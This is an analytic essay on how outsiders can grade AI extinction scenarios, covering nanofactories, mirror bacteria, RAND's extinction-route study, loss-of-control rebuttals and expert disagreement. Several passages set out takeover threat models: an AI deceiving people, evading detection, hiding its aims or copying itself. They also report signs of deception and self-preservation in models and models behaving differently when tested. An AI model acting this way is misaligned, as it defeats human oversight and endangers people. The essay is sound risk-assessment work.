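Moriarty's failure doesn't refute the first row, because his team never got far enough to test it. In 2023, titotal guessed that such factories would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all. AI was then helping titotal's own research mostly with coding and paperwork, so the guess deserves less weight now. At least two private companies have also pursued mechanosynthesis, and their publications are the first place to look when updating the table.

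### Objections from both sides

Neither titotal nor Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, expected the machine in Yudkowsky's story. Kokotajlo accepted that ordinary research would probably not produce a diamondoid factory in our lifetimes, but he thought titotal had missed the main question, which was whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. He put the chance that such a factory is possible in principle at 80 percent. His self-described wild guess was a 50 percent chance that superintelligences would build some very powerful nanofactory, but only about 5 percent that it would be diamondoid. titotal put the diamondoid version between 0 and 10 percent even in principle, but agreed that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is very likely possible.

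Kokotajlo and titotal disagreed partly about how quickly an AI could run experiments. titotal wrote that an AI learning Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute, but a good quantum chemistry simulation can take weeks. In a laboratory, someone also has to order parts, prepare samples and maintain the equipment. An automated laboratory could do without these people, but people would have to build it. Kokotajlo thought that a million superintelligences with an obedient country behind them could have one within a couple of years.

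Yudkowsky commented in November 2023 that he had mostly switched to saying "covalently bonded" bacteria because the word "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of known ways to build diamond by mechanosynthesis. Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, are strong. They link the chain of a protein, but mostly weaker forces keep the chain folded, so a machine with covalent bonds throughout could be much tougher than a living cell. The new phrase covers diamond and countless other materials, so it is more likely to describe something possible. But it gives someone like Moriarty no particular process to try, which lowers the claim from grade 2 to grade 1.

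People who say that such machines are impossible should face the same questions. bhauth (2023), in *grey goo is unlikely*, lists more than a dozen chemical objections to microscopic replicators that outdo living cells. One is that building diamond at ordinary temperatures requires a high vacuum, and a cell-sized machine would let gas in whenever it moved material across its wall. Another is that nothing can remove carbon atoms from diamond at low temperature, so it's hard to see how a machine with a diamond shell could divide. These are real processes, but few of the objections include numbers. One reader complained that a long list of quick points, each needing an expert to judge, mostly produces misunderstandings, and asked for a few strong ones instead. Outsiders can ask anyone making a technical case which single point would be enough by itself, and then take that point to a specialist.

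### Mirror bacteria

Nobody has made mirror bacteria either, but the warning about them is much easier to assess. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life uses only one. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, while DNA and RNA are right-handed. In a mirror bacterium, all of these would be reversed.

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, called for nobody to create one. Their article appeared in *Science* in December 2024 with 38 authors, among them synthetic biologists, immunologists and ecologists, and a 299-page technical report came with it. Some of the authors had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves one day, and most had begun by doubting that there was a serious risk. Their argument breaks up easily into steps:

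| Step | Field | What stands behind it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone makes a living mirror bacterium | Synthetic biology | Chemists can make large mirror proteins and long stretches of mirror DNA, but not a mirror cell | 2 |
| 2. It finds enough food inside a body | Microbiology | Some nutrients have no handedness | 2 |
| 3. It gets in through the skin, gut or lungs | Physiology | Ordinary bacteria do this regularly | 4 |
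| 4. The body responds weakly to its proteins | Immunology | Experiments with mirror proteins | 3 |
| 5. The rest of the immune system fails to clear it | Immunology | Nearly all known detectors of microbes recognise handed molecules | 2 |
| 6. Its growth makes the host ill or kills it | Medicine | Comparison with ordinary infections | 2 |
| 7. It persists and spreads outdoors | Ecology | The viruses that attack bacteria could not infect it, and many predators may be unable to eat it | 2 |
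| 8. People can't stop it | Public health | They could treat some patients, but not whole ecosystems | 2 |

Steps 3 and 4 have the most direct experimental support. Before the immune system can mount a full response to a foreign protein, it has to cut the protein into pieces and display them. Experiments have shown that mirror proteins resist the cutting and don't reliably trigger antibodies. Step 5 extends this from single proteins to a whole organism, which nobody has tested. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) notes that this step could turn out differently, because some defences are less sensitive to handedness and might still respond, and it isn't known whether the white blood cells that swallow bacteria could take in and kill mirror ones.

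Adamala and colleagues conclude only that they cannot rule out a mirror bacterium that invades many ecosystems and causes lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Other writers have gone further. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, says the group warned of an existential risk to humanity. McCarty and Moorhouse, in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, quote the technical report as saying that such organisms could drive vulnerable plant and animal species to extinction, which is a different claim.

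### Two years of scrutiny

Because the authors had laid out their steps, other specialists could say which ones they doubted. David Perrin, a synthetic chemist at the University of British Columbia, thought the *Science* article inflated the danger, although he found the technical report more reasoned. According to AAI, he wanted more on how the immune system could respond, what makes bacteria harmful, and the many drugs that might work. These are objections to steps 5, 6 and 8, and an immunologist or a pharmacologist can investigate each one.

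In January 2025 the British government's chief scientific adviser convened experts to discuss the same question. The published notes, *Mirror life* (Government Office for Science, 2025), report some consensus that mirror organisms are at least decades away. The participants said that reversed molecules might help a bacterium avoid the immune system but also stop it from doing some of the things that make bacteria dangerous, such as invading cells, and they did not know how these effects would balance out. They thought that some existing antibiotics could treat an infection, but that nobody could use antibiotics on entire ecosystems. Two of the twelve participants, Greg Winter and Patrick Yizhi Cai, had also signed the *Science* article, so the meeting was a partly independent check.

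David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who co-wrote the *Science* paper, said that he and his colleagues had hoped to find a fatal flaw in their logic and could not, according to Stanford CISAC's *Health Policy Forum*. That is some evidence for the argument because the group covers so many fields, but authors checking their own work can't raise a step to grade 4. In 2025 more than a hundred scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris to examine the feasibility and the risks.

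Official bodies took up the scenario in 2026. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) calls catastrophic harm plausible and puts the capability to create mirror life at least a decade away. Much of this comes from the *Science* article, so it shows that WHO's advisers found the analysis credible but adds no new evidence. In March the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. Participants at a US National Academies workshop (2026) discussed the ecological steps, including possible effects on food webs. The most recent estimate of timing, 10 to 30 years, comes from a RAND paper, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026). One of Glickstein's four co-authors had signed the *Science* article.

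bhauth, who has a chemistry background, isn't worried about mirror life but gives no immunological reason. bhauth suggests that influential scientists spoke up when they did because of the politics around COVID-19's origins, which would have no bearing on step 5 even if it were true. bhauth also sees no real benefit in making mirror life and suggests that people not make it.

Some of these steps will probably never reach grade 4, and shouldn't. The British participants noted that people won't understand many of the risks unless mirror life exists, and Adamala and colleagues want to prevent its creation. They propose studying how the immune system reacts to mirror molecules, which doesn't carry that danger and could raise or lower the grade of step 5. When a full demonstration would be dangerous, the lack of one doesn't count against the people giving the warning. The lack of a demonstration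 does count against the diamondoid tip, because using a tip to place two carbon atoms on a surface would endanger nobody.

The *Science* paper is not about AI. An AI scenario that used mirror bacteria could reuse the paper's grades for its biological claims, but would still need separate support for the claims that an AI wants this outcome, gets the bacteria made and isn't stopped.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

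Yudkowsky and Soares would say that judging a scenario by its mechanism misses the point. They argue that humanity would lose to a superintelligence just as a beginner loses to a chess grandmaster, whether or not diamondoid bacteria were a good guess at the method. Kokotajlo similarly said that people in the nineteenth century could have predicted heavier-than-air flight without knowing how to build an aeroplane.

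In chess, the Elo rating system predicts that a player who is *d* points stronger will score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) on average, which is about 91 percent for a gap of 400 points and 99 percent for 800. The formula contains nothing about openings or endgames, but it does need both players' ratings, which come from many earlier games played under the same rules.

The argument therefore supports the conditional claim that if two sides are in a contest and one is far better at it, the other loses. It doesn't specify what losing involves. In chess that means checkmate, but for humanity it could mean permanent loss of control with everyone still alive.

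It also depends on a large advantage in thinking carrying over to the physical world. A chess program can improve by playing itself millions of times, because the board in its memory is as good as a real one. A simulated diamond surface is only an approximation, and Moriarty's team lost ten months to a problem that the simulations didn't include. Starting positions matter too, since a beginner with a full set of pieces will beat a grandmaster who has only a king. People currently run the laboratories, power stations and armies. The handicap this gives AI shrinks as people hand over control, but it is an open question how big a handicap superior intelligence can overcome. titotal and Kokotajlo's argument about automated laboratories was really about that question.

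The aeroplane example also makes predictions about technology look more reliable than they are, because people remember the ones that came true. titotal found a failed one from 1999, in which Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

Even if the chess argument is entirely right, it is no more evidence for diamondoid bacteria than for mirror bacteria, the end of farming or a method that nobody has thought of. Knowing that a grandmaster will win gives you no reason to expect checkmate with a knight on move 31. The argument therefore can't raise the grade of any particular mechanism. It needs its own row on the sheet, with a claim such as "AI gains a decisive advantage over people in the physical world". Machine learning researchers can judge part of that claim, and experimental scientists can judge how far thinking can replace experiments.

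It is harder to judge whether a failed mechanism should count against the chess argument. Kokotajlo said that the failure of Yudkowsky's mechanism was very little evidence, since Yudkowsky was an amateur making a first guess. How little depends on how often such guesses are right. Someone might start out 50 percent confident that a superintelligence could find a workable route, and think that, if there is one, any example an author gives has a 30 percent chance of working. One failed example would lower their confidence to 41 percent, and five independent failures would lower it to 14 percent. If they gave each example only a 5 percent chance, five failures would leave them at 44 percent. Kokotajlo's view is consistent, but if an amateur's example was so unlikely to work, it should never have persuaded anyone either.

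A low grade is less reassuring when people could reach a step without understanding how it works. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near making an atomic bomb, because nobody can build one without understanding how it works. AI companies grow their systems by training them and don't fully understand the results, so a system could become dangerously capable before anyone can explain how. A low grade in the row for superhuman AI therefore tells an outsider little about how far away it is. A diamondoid factory is more like the bomb, because someone, human or AI, would have to design it.

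## Checking whether the mechanism reaches extinction

A scenario can have a sound mechanism and still leave people alive. On the sheet for Larsen's virus, the step of making an AI-designed virus scored 3, but the claim that the virus kills every human scored 0. An outsider can often test a final step like that with a bounding calculation, without knowing the field in depth.

The method is to give every uncertain quantity the value that most favours the catastrophe, within reason, and see whether the outcome still falls short of extinction. If it does, nobody has to settle the uncertain values, because more realistic ones would only make the catastrophe smaller. If the calculation does reach extinction, it proves much less, because the result depends on everything going wrong at once. The calculation also needs a threshold for how much of the cause it would take to kill everyone, which people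 often leave out.

### How many people would be left

A disease that infected everyone on Earth and killed 99.99 percent of them would still leave 800,000 survivors out of eight billion people. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, gives this example in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* and adds that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. For fewer than 4,000 of today's 8.3 billion people to survive, the disease would have to leave no more than about one person in two million alive.

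Who survives also matters. If the disease spared one person in 10,000 at random, a town of 50,000 would have five people left, who would have to feed themselves and find others. If it instead missed a few remote islands, the survivors would already live together and know how to get food. A few thousand islanders might well do better than 800,000 people scattered around the world.

Warnings often contain the opposite mistake of assuming perfect delivery. Broad and Metz write in *AI could possibly end humanity* that a single gallon of anthrax could end human life "if suitably distributed", but distributing it is nearly all of the difficulty. Factories make enough bullets every year to shoot everyone on Earth, yet that doesn't mean the ammunition industry could cause extinction. Dividing a quantity by the lethal dose gives the number of deaths only if delivery is perfect, so delivery needs its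 own row on the sheet.

A scenario that combines several disasters may leave more survivors than their separate death rates suggest, because the same people tend to survive each one. Three disasters that each kill 99 percent of people would leave only 8,300 of 8.3 billion if each struck at random. But someone on a remote island is likely to escape the disease, the bombs and the breakdown of trade.

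### RAND's three routes

Vermeer, the engineer Emily Lathrop and the mathematician Alvin Moon applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. They then tried to refute it with scenarios involving nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count a collapse of civilisation as extinction.

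This hypothesis is testable because one good counterexample would refute it. But "conclusively" is a high bar, and a scenario that falls short of it could still be worth worrying about.

The nuclear part is closest to a pure bounding calculation. In the worst case, an AI controls all of the world's warheads, a little over 12,000. Vermeer writes that they couldn't irradiate all usable farmland. This is easy to believe, since cropland and pasture cover roughly 48 million square kilometres, and each warhead would have to poison about 4,000 of them, an area the size of Rhode Island. He adds that even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the attack would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

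The comparison with the dinosaurs is weaker than it looks because it gives an upper limit on the smoke, not the minimum needed to cause human extinction. A smaller amount might still be enough, and researchers disagree about whether people would survive such an impact. Climate modellers provide better evidence. They estimate that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, which would leave about three billion alive. Another team predicts much less soot.

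The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND's report as finding "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" through nuclear war. In October 2026 the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health gave nuclear war "extinction potential" this century, though with a low likelihood, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. The commission describes a famine that would affect every region, including those far from the fighting. Such a famine could leave survivors in every region, so it doesn't contradict RAND's finding.

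Vermeer and his colleagues judged that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone infected, and that AI could help spread them around the world quickly. But communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to go after them one by one. Meanwhile, the power stations and data centres it runs on would be losing their staff, and they expected that this infrastructure "would almost certainly shut down". They could not rule out extinction by this route, but they also could not determine whether it was likely.

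Deliberate heating came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Vermeer argues that carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough because people could move to the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. He writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the plastic people make in a year, would make all of Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat and a "potential falsification" of the hypothesis, but finds it unclear how AI would help bring it about.

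The doubtful step here is secrecy. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found from air samples that someone was still making a banned ozone-destroying gas, although the excess emissions were only about 13,000 tonnes a year. If an AI stockpiled 300 million tonnes, a leak of one part in 10,000 would release 30,000 tonnes. People would probably notice, and the scenario would then depend on whether they could do anything about it.

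In all three routes, an AI would need the same four things:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection;
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

RAND's team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these requirements were missing. On an assessment sheet, they are rows shared by every route, so the combined probability of the routes can't exceed the probability that all the requirements are met.

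| Route | RAND's finding | Main obstacle | What would weaken the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to reach extinction | Too few warheads for so many dispersed people | Much larger arsenals, or a second disaster that kills the survivors |
| Pathogens | Cannot be ruled out | Isolated communities, and infrastructure that fails without staff | Robots that can run power stations and reach remote places |
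| Heating | A true threat, but AI's part in it is unclear | Making so much gas without anyone stopping it | Automated chemical plants that nobody inspects |

The entry about a second disaster comes from the report, which notes that a pathogen would not have to kill more than 99 percent of people if someone also fired nuclear weapons at the remaining population centres, and that a small, impoverished population might not survive the next natural catastrophe. This is the best argument against treating the three routes separately, although isolated people are also hard to target with missiles.

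The four requirements can also serve as warning signs. For nuclear weapons, one sign besides the deliberate use of AI in the chain of decision would be a model gaining unauthorized access to command systems, according to the Los Angeles Times. Other signs are harder to interpret. Researchers have already found early indications of deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication in advanced models, according to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, but nobody agrees on which signs matter most, and models may behave differently when they are being tested. Moon has since looked to ecology for better signs. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, derives three indicators from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems.

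### Losing control first

A month after the RAND report appeared, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. Its main objection was that those who take power by force seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01 percent of the Dutch population. The reply argues that an AI could take control of the world in a similar way and then cause extinction, if that were its goal, by any means and over any length of time. RAND had instead asked whether an attack could kill everyone.

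Unlimited time makes extinction easier to reach. An attack that killed 99.99 percent of 8.3 billion people would leave 830,000, and a second that killed the same share would leave 83. Extinction could also happen without violence, whatever the size of the nuclear arsenal. If women had one child each on average, each generation would be about half the size of the one before, and 8.3 billion people would dwindle to nobody in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years.

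The objection also has weak points. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and fought them for several days, and the figure of 0.01 percent leaves out that army and the fighting, which made the threat credible. An AI would need some equivalent of that army, which is RAND's requirement of control over physical systems. It would also have to keep that control. If people had a 10 percent chance of regaining control in each century, the chance that an AI kept it for ten centuries would be 35 percent. The Dutch got their country back after five years, but they needed foreign armies, which wouldn't exist if the whole world had lost control. Finally, the AI must have some reason to get rid of people, or at least not to keep them, and the reply covers this with the words "if desired".

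The Observatory also complained that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. This is a fair complaint, and it applies to any study of specific methods. But as one reader of the reply pointed out, the Observatory didn't offer a fourth method. It did suggest that an AI could hire people where RAND thought it would need robots, and it praised the study for examining what AI could do instead of what it would want.

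The RAND result still applies in full to any scenario in which a single attack kills everybody, such as Larsen's virus or Yudkowsky's bacteria that all strike at the same moment. Its requirement that the AI be able to run without human maintainers applies to every other scenario too, since any route to extinction leaves no maintainers. But an AI in secure control could take decades to build robots while people still worked in the power stations.

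The requirement of secrecy no longer holds once people can't intervene. This also weakens RAND's requirement of an intention to kill. RAND argued that nobody could overheat the planet by accident, because whoever did it would have to hide the work. An AI with nobody to hide from could do it as a side effect of something else, much as the machines in Critch and Tsimerman's farming scenario cause a famine by covering fields with solar panels. Vermeer's conclusion that extinction would be very hard to bring about therefore applies to a humanity that still controls its weapons, factories and laboratories.

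Moon has since studied the slower route as well, but that work is about loss of control, not extinction. He and the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux modelled how AI could erode people's capacity to set and pursue their own goals. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux warns that there may be no clear moment when people lose this capacity, only a threshold beyond which AI has shaped all the options they choose between.

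### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

During the Second World War, physicists had to check an extinction scenario. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project Astrophysics*, recount that Edward Teller suggested at a 1942 meeting in Berkeley that the heat of an atomic bomb might start a fusion chain reaction in the atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, according to Compton's later account, retold in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others worked through the physics before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote the publicly available version in August 1946, so it may differ from what the physicists had on paper before the test.

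Air is mostly nitrogen. When two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough to react, they release energy, which heats the air and could set off further reactions. But very hot air loses energy, because its electrons give off X-rays as they fly past nuclei, and the X-rays escape. The reactions can spread only if they produce energy faster than the X-rays carry it away.

Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei react at such temperatures, so the physicists made worst-case assumptions. They supposed that nuclei react every time they touch, that each reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts, at the high end of what was possible, and that all this energy stays where it is produced. Energy losses still exceeded gains, by a factor of about 1.6 where the margin was narrowest, at a little over 100 billion degrees. To heat enough air to that temperature, a fission bomb would have had to burn more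 than a thousand tonnes of its material completely, whereas the Trinity bomb burned about one kilogram. In a larger fireball, the X-rays would also pick up energy from the hot electrons on their way out and cool the air faster.

In 1979 two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked what it would take to ignite the planet. They found that the oceans could burn if they contained twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do, and if someone set off a 20-million-megaton bomb in them, about 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded.

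Calculation could settle whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere because the answer depended on comparing the energy gained with the energy lost. The physicists knew which nuclei the air contains. They hadn't measured how often those nuclei react, but they could set an upper limit because nuclei can't react more often than they collide. Unlike an intelligent adversary, nitrogen also can't adapt when one way of burning fails. Konopinski and his colleagues still admitted a remote possibility that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself. They called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

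Some steps in AI scenarios can be checked by calculation, such as how much farmland the solar panels would have to cover, how much heat Freitas's replicators would give off, and how long a power station could run on its stored fuel once deliveries stop. For other steps, calculation helps little. Nobody knows how persuasive an AI could be to a laboratory technician, and the physical limit on how much computing a kilogram of matter can do is too far above any existing computer to rule out anything of interest. Calculation is also less decisive against an intelligent opponent, who will look for another route if one is blocked.

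Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, a commentary from September 2026, presents the ignition check as a model for the AI debate. It argues that companies who warn of catastrophe owe the public extraordinary evidence. The history supports this only in part. The physicists did test an alarming hypothesis instead of just repeating it, but nobody told Teller to provide extraordinary evidence that the air would burn. Before anyone set off a bomb, his colleagues set out to show that it would not, using assumptions chosen to make that hard. Following their example in AI would mean asking developers to show that a system can't cause a disaster, as well as asking those who warn to show that it can.

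### When the calculation itself is wrong

Los Alamos physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test, on 1 March 1954, to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model had left out the reactions of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Their forecast is not quite comparable to the margin of 1.6 that Konopinski and his colleagues calculated, because the forecast was a best guess, while the margin was what remained after settling every doubt in favour of ignition. But a calculation that leaves out an important process looks just as convincing as a complete one.

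Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Castle Bravo to make a general point. If a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that is the chance of disaster provided the report's argument is sound. The full probability has a second part:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here X is the disaster, A means that the argument is sound, and P(X|A) is the chance of the disaster if the argument is sound. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The first part is 0.999 times the report's figure of one in a billion. The second is one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of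 error, so lowering the one in a billion to one in a trillion would make almost no difference.

Assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance that an argument is flawed is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They separate errors into three kinds. The theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years before anyone knew about radioactive heating. The model can leave something out, as with Castle Bravo. Or someone can make a mistake in the calculation, such as the mix-up of imperial and metric units that caused NASA to lose a Mars spacecraft in 1999.

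Particle accelerators provide a test case. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, some people feared that it could create a form of matter that would convert the whole planet. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, and with a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step, it would have a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong. It did have a flaw. It relied on the fact that natural collisions in space had never destroyed the Earth, which is weaker evidence than it seems because people can only ever live on a planet that has survived. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed and repaired the flaw. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a real danger, but nobody knew that during those five years.

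*Probing the Improbable* criticizes the most confident reassurances. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had studied the safety of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, put the chance of a black-hole disaster there below one in 10^40. The physics may well give that figure, but treating it as the actual chance of disaster implies that Mangano could make an astronomical number of such arguments without a single mistake.

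RAND's nuclear finding is much more modest, but the formula applies to it too. Suppose extinction is impossible if RAND's argument is sound, but there is a 5 percent chance that researchers have badly misjudged the smoke or people's ability to live through it. Suppose also that, if they have, an all-out war has a 2 percent chance of killing everyone. The probability of extinction is then 0.05 × 0.02, or one in a thousand, for each such war. These inputs are guesses, but anyone who calls extinction impossible has to defend a zero for one of them.

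A critic might object that this reasoning makes everything dangerous, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nothing connects a pencil to the end of the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to be fatal and the two risks cancel out. On their answer, anyone who proposes a risk must give some reason why one choice is riskier than the other, and a mere possibility is not enough. They also apply their formula to their own work. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that their whole approach is mistaken, the one in a billion estimate still becomes about one in ten million.

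When an argument warns of extinction, allowing for the chance that it is flawed lowers the estimate instead of raising it. MIRI, the institute that Soares runs, writes that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like today's understanding, "the expected outcome is human extinction". A reader might put the chance of extinction at 99 percent if the argument is sound and 10 percent if it is flawed. Their total should be 72 percent if they think there is a 30 percent chance of a flaw, and 28 percent if they think there is an 80 percent chance. Most of the difference between those totals comes from how they judge the quality of the argument, and little from the 99 percent.

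When a probability estimate is in the middle of the range, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is wrong hardly matters. Carlsmith's 5 percent would stay at 5 percent. But arguments about future AI are far more likely than that to be wrong, because the theory behind them is less settled than particle physics. If someone gave Carlsmith's argument an even chance of being flawed, and put the risk at 10 percent if it was, their overall estimate would be 7.5 percent. Two thirds of that estimate would come from what they believed before reading him, and they should be ready to explain that belief.

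A second argument helps only if it could fail for a different reason than the first. The later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider is a good model. It first argued that any black holes would evaporate, then that any which did not evaporate would keep an electric charge, in which case natural collisions would already have exposed the danger. Finally, it argued that even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. RAND's case has a somewhat similar structure. The shortage of warheads and the AI's need for maintainers are separate obstacles, so a mistake about soot would not remove the second. If five warnings all assume the same leap to superintelligence, a mistake in that assumption would undermine all five.

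Ord and colleagues also recommend checking an argument against smaller, more frequent accidents if it makes predictions about them. Anyone who argued before July 2026 that test environments would reliably contain AI agents was making such a prediction, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that it was wrong.

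## Deciding whose expertise counts for which step

Anyone can work out how many people would survive a disease that kills 99.99 percent of those it infects. Whether an AI could design such a disease is a question for virologists, and they may disagree. A reader then has to choose between specialists without becoming one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, examined how a novice can do this, assuming that the novice has no opinion on the subject worth relying on and no time to acquire one. He listed five kinds of evidence that might help:

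- how well each expert answers the other's arguments;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- what other specialists think of their competence, including through degrees and other credentials;
- their interests and biases;
- their record of being right.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* notes that someone faced with conflicting experts can assess either the issue or the experts, and that Goldman chose the experts because novices know too little to assess the issue. With catastrophe scenarios, a reader can do some of each. Counting survivors or solar panels takes only arithmetic, so Goldman's evidence about experts is for the rows of the assessment sheet where arithmetic isn't enough.

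### Has each side answered the other?

When two experts disagree, a novice may see that one answers every point the other makes, while the other leaves several unanswered. The novice can't tell whether the answers are correct, but Goldman argues that the pattern is still some evidence, because the best explanation for it may be that one expert knows more. Quick, fluent answers are much weaker evidence, since practised debaters and coached witnesses give them too.

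In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Timothy Gowers describes failing this test. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky about extinction, which was never released. His main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now thinks most of his objections were the sort that make people who know the subject roll their eyes.

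Gowers sorts arguments into layers. The bottom layer contains whatever comes to mind first, the next contains the common replies, and the one above contains the replies to those. He doesn't try to persuade anyone of a particular probability. He asks only that people who dismiss the risk for a bottom-layer reason realise that it has an answer, and that they need an answer to that answer. The same test applies to people who warn, who make the last two opening arguments here:

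| Opening argument | Usual reply | What the next answer has to address |
|---|---|---|
| An AI has no desires, so it can't want to kill anyone | A chess program has no feelings, but it reliably steers towards winning | Whether AI systems pursue aims as consistently in the world as on a board |
| People could switch it off | An AI that expected this could hide its aims or copy itself elsewhere | Whether a model could do so against real safeguards |
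| A superintelligence would find a way | Experiments take time, and people run the laboratories | How fast anyone could automate the laboratories |
| An engineered disease could kill everyone | Isolated communities would survive | How the AI would reach them, and who would run its power stations |

An outsider can look up the usual reply to a critic's main objection and check whether the critic has dealt with it. Guerrero-Saade's "sci-fi" is a label, with no argument to check. RAND's team made a much fuller argument, but the Existential Risk Observatory answered that an AI could take control first and kill later, and Moon then studied gradual loss of control. Someone who now cites the RAND report as the last word has missed both that reply and Moon's later work.

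Astrologers have plenty of replies to their critics, so having a reply to everything doesn't make a position true. But a novice can sometimes see when a reply misses the point. For example, Smalley replied to Drexler by criticizing molecular assemblers with "fingers," which Drexler had never proposed.

### Agreement and credentials

Ten experts who agree are better evidence than one only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman shows why with probabilities. When the novice learns that expert X believes a claim H, the odds on H should go up by the factor

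P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)

When expert X already believes a claim H, learning that expert Y agrees multiplies the odds of H by the probability that Y would agree if H were true, divided by the probability that Y would agree if H were false. Both probabilities assume that X believes H. If Y copies everything X believes, both are 1 and the odds don't change. The odds also don't change if Y follows X 80 percent of the time whether or not H is true.

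Suppose a reader gives a claim a 10 percent chance, and each expert is twice as likely to believe it if it's true as if it's false. One expert's belief raises the chance to 18 percent. Ten experts who came to believe it independently would raise it above 99 percent, but if nine of them had only adopted the first one's view, it would stay at 18. Warnings about AI often go back to a few writers, as do many of the dismissals, so a reader learns little from counting the people on each side without knowing how they formed their views.

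Goldman allows that an expert who hears a colleague's reasons, looks hard for flaws and ends up agreeing can still count separately from that colleague. Most of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria began as doubters, so their agreement counts for more than that of people who joined because they were already worried.

Credentials are a kind of agreement too, since other specialists award them, and they apply only to the field in which those specialists work. Tsimerman, who co-wrote the scenario about the end of farming, received a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. The medal is strong evidence of his ability in mathematics, but none of the nine rows in the farming table is about mathematics. Gowers agrees with him that mathematical training makes people well suited to work on AI safety. That may well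 be right for building a theory of safe AI systems, but the training doesn't help anyone estimate the price of farmland.

### People who can do the work and people who can discuss it

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans draw a distinction that suits these scenarios. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field and add to it. People with interactional expertise can discuss that work competently with those who do it, but can't do it themselves. They learn this by talking with practitioners over a long time. Collins and Evans argue that reading papers isn't enough, partly because a newcomer can't tell which papers the field takes seriously.

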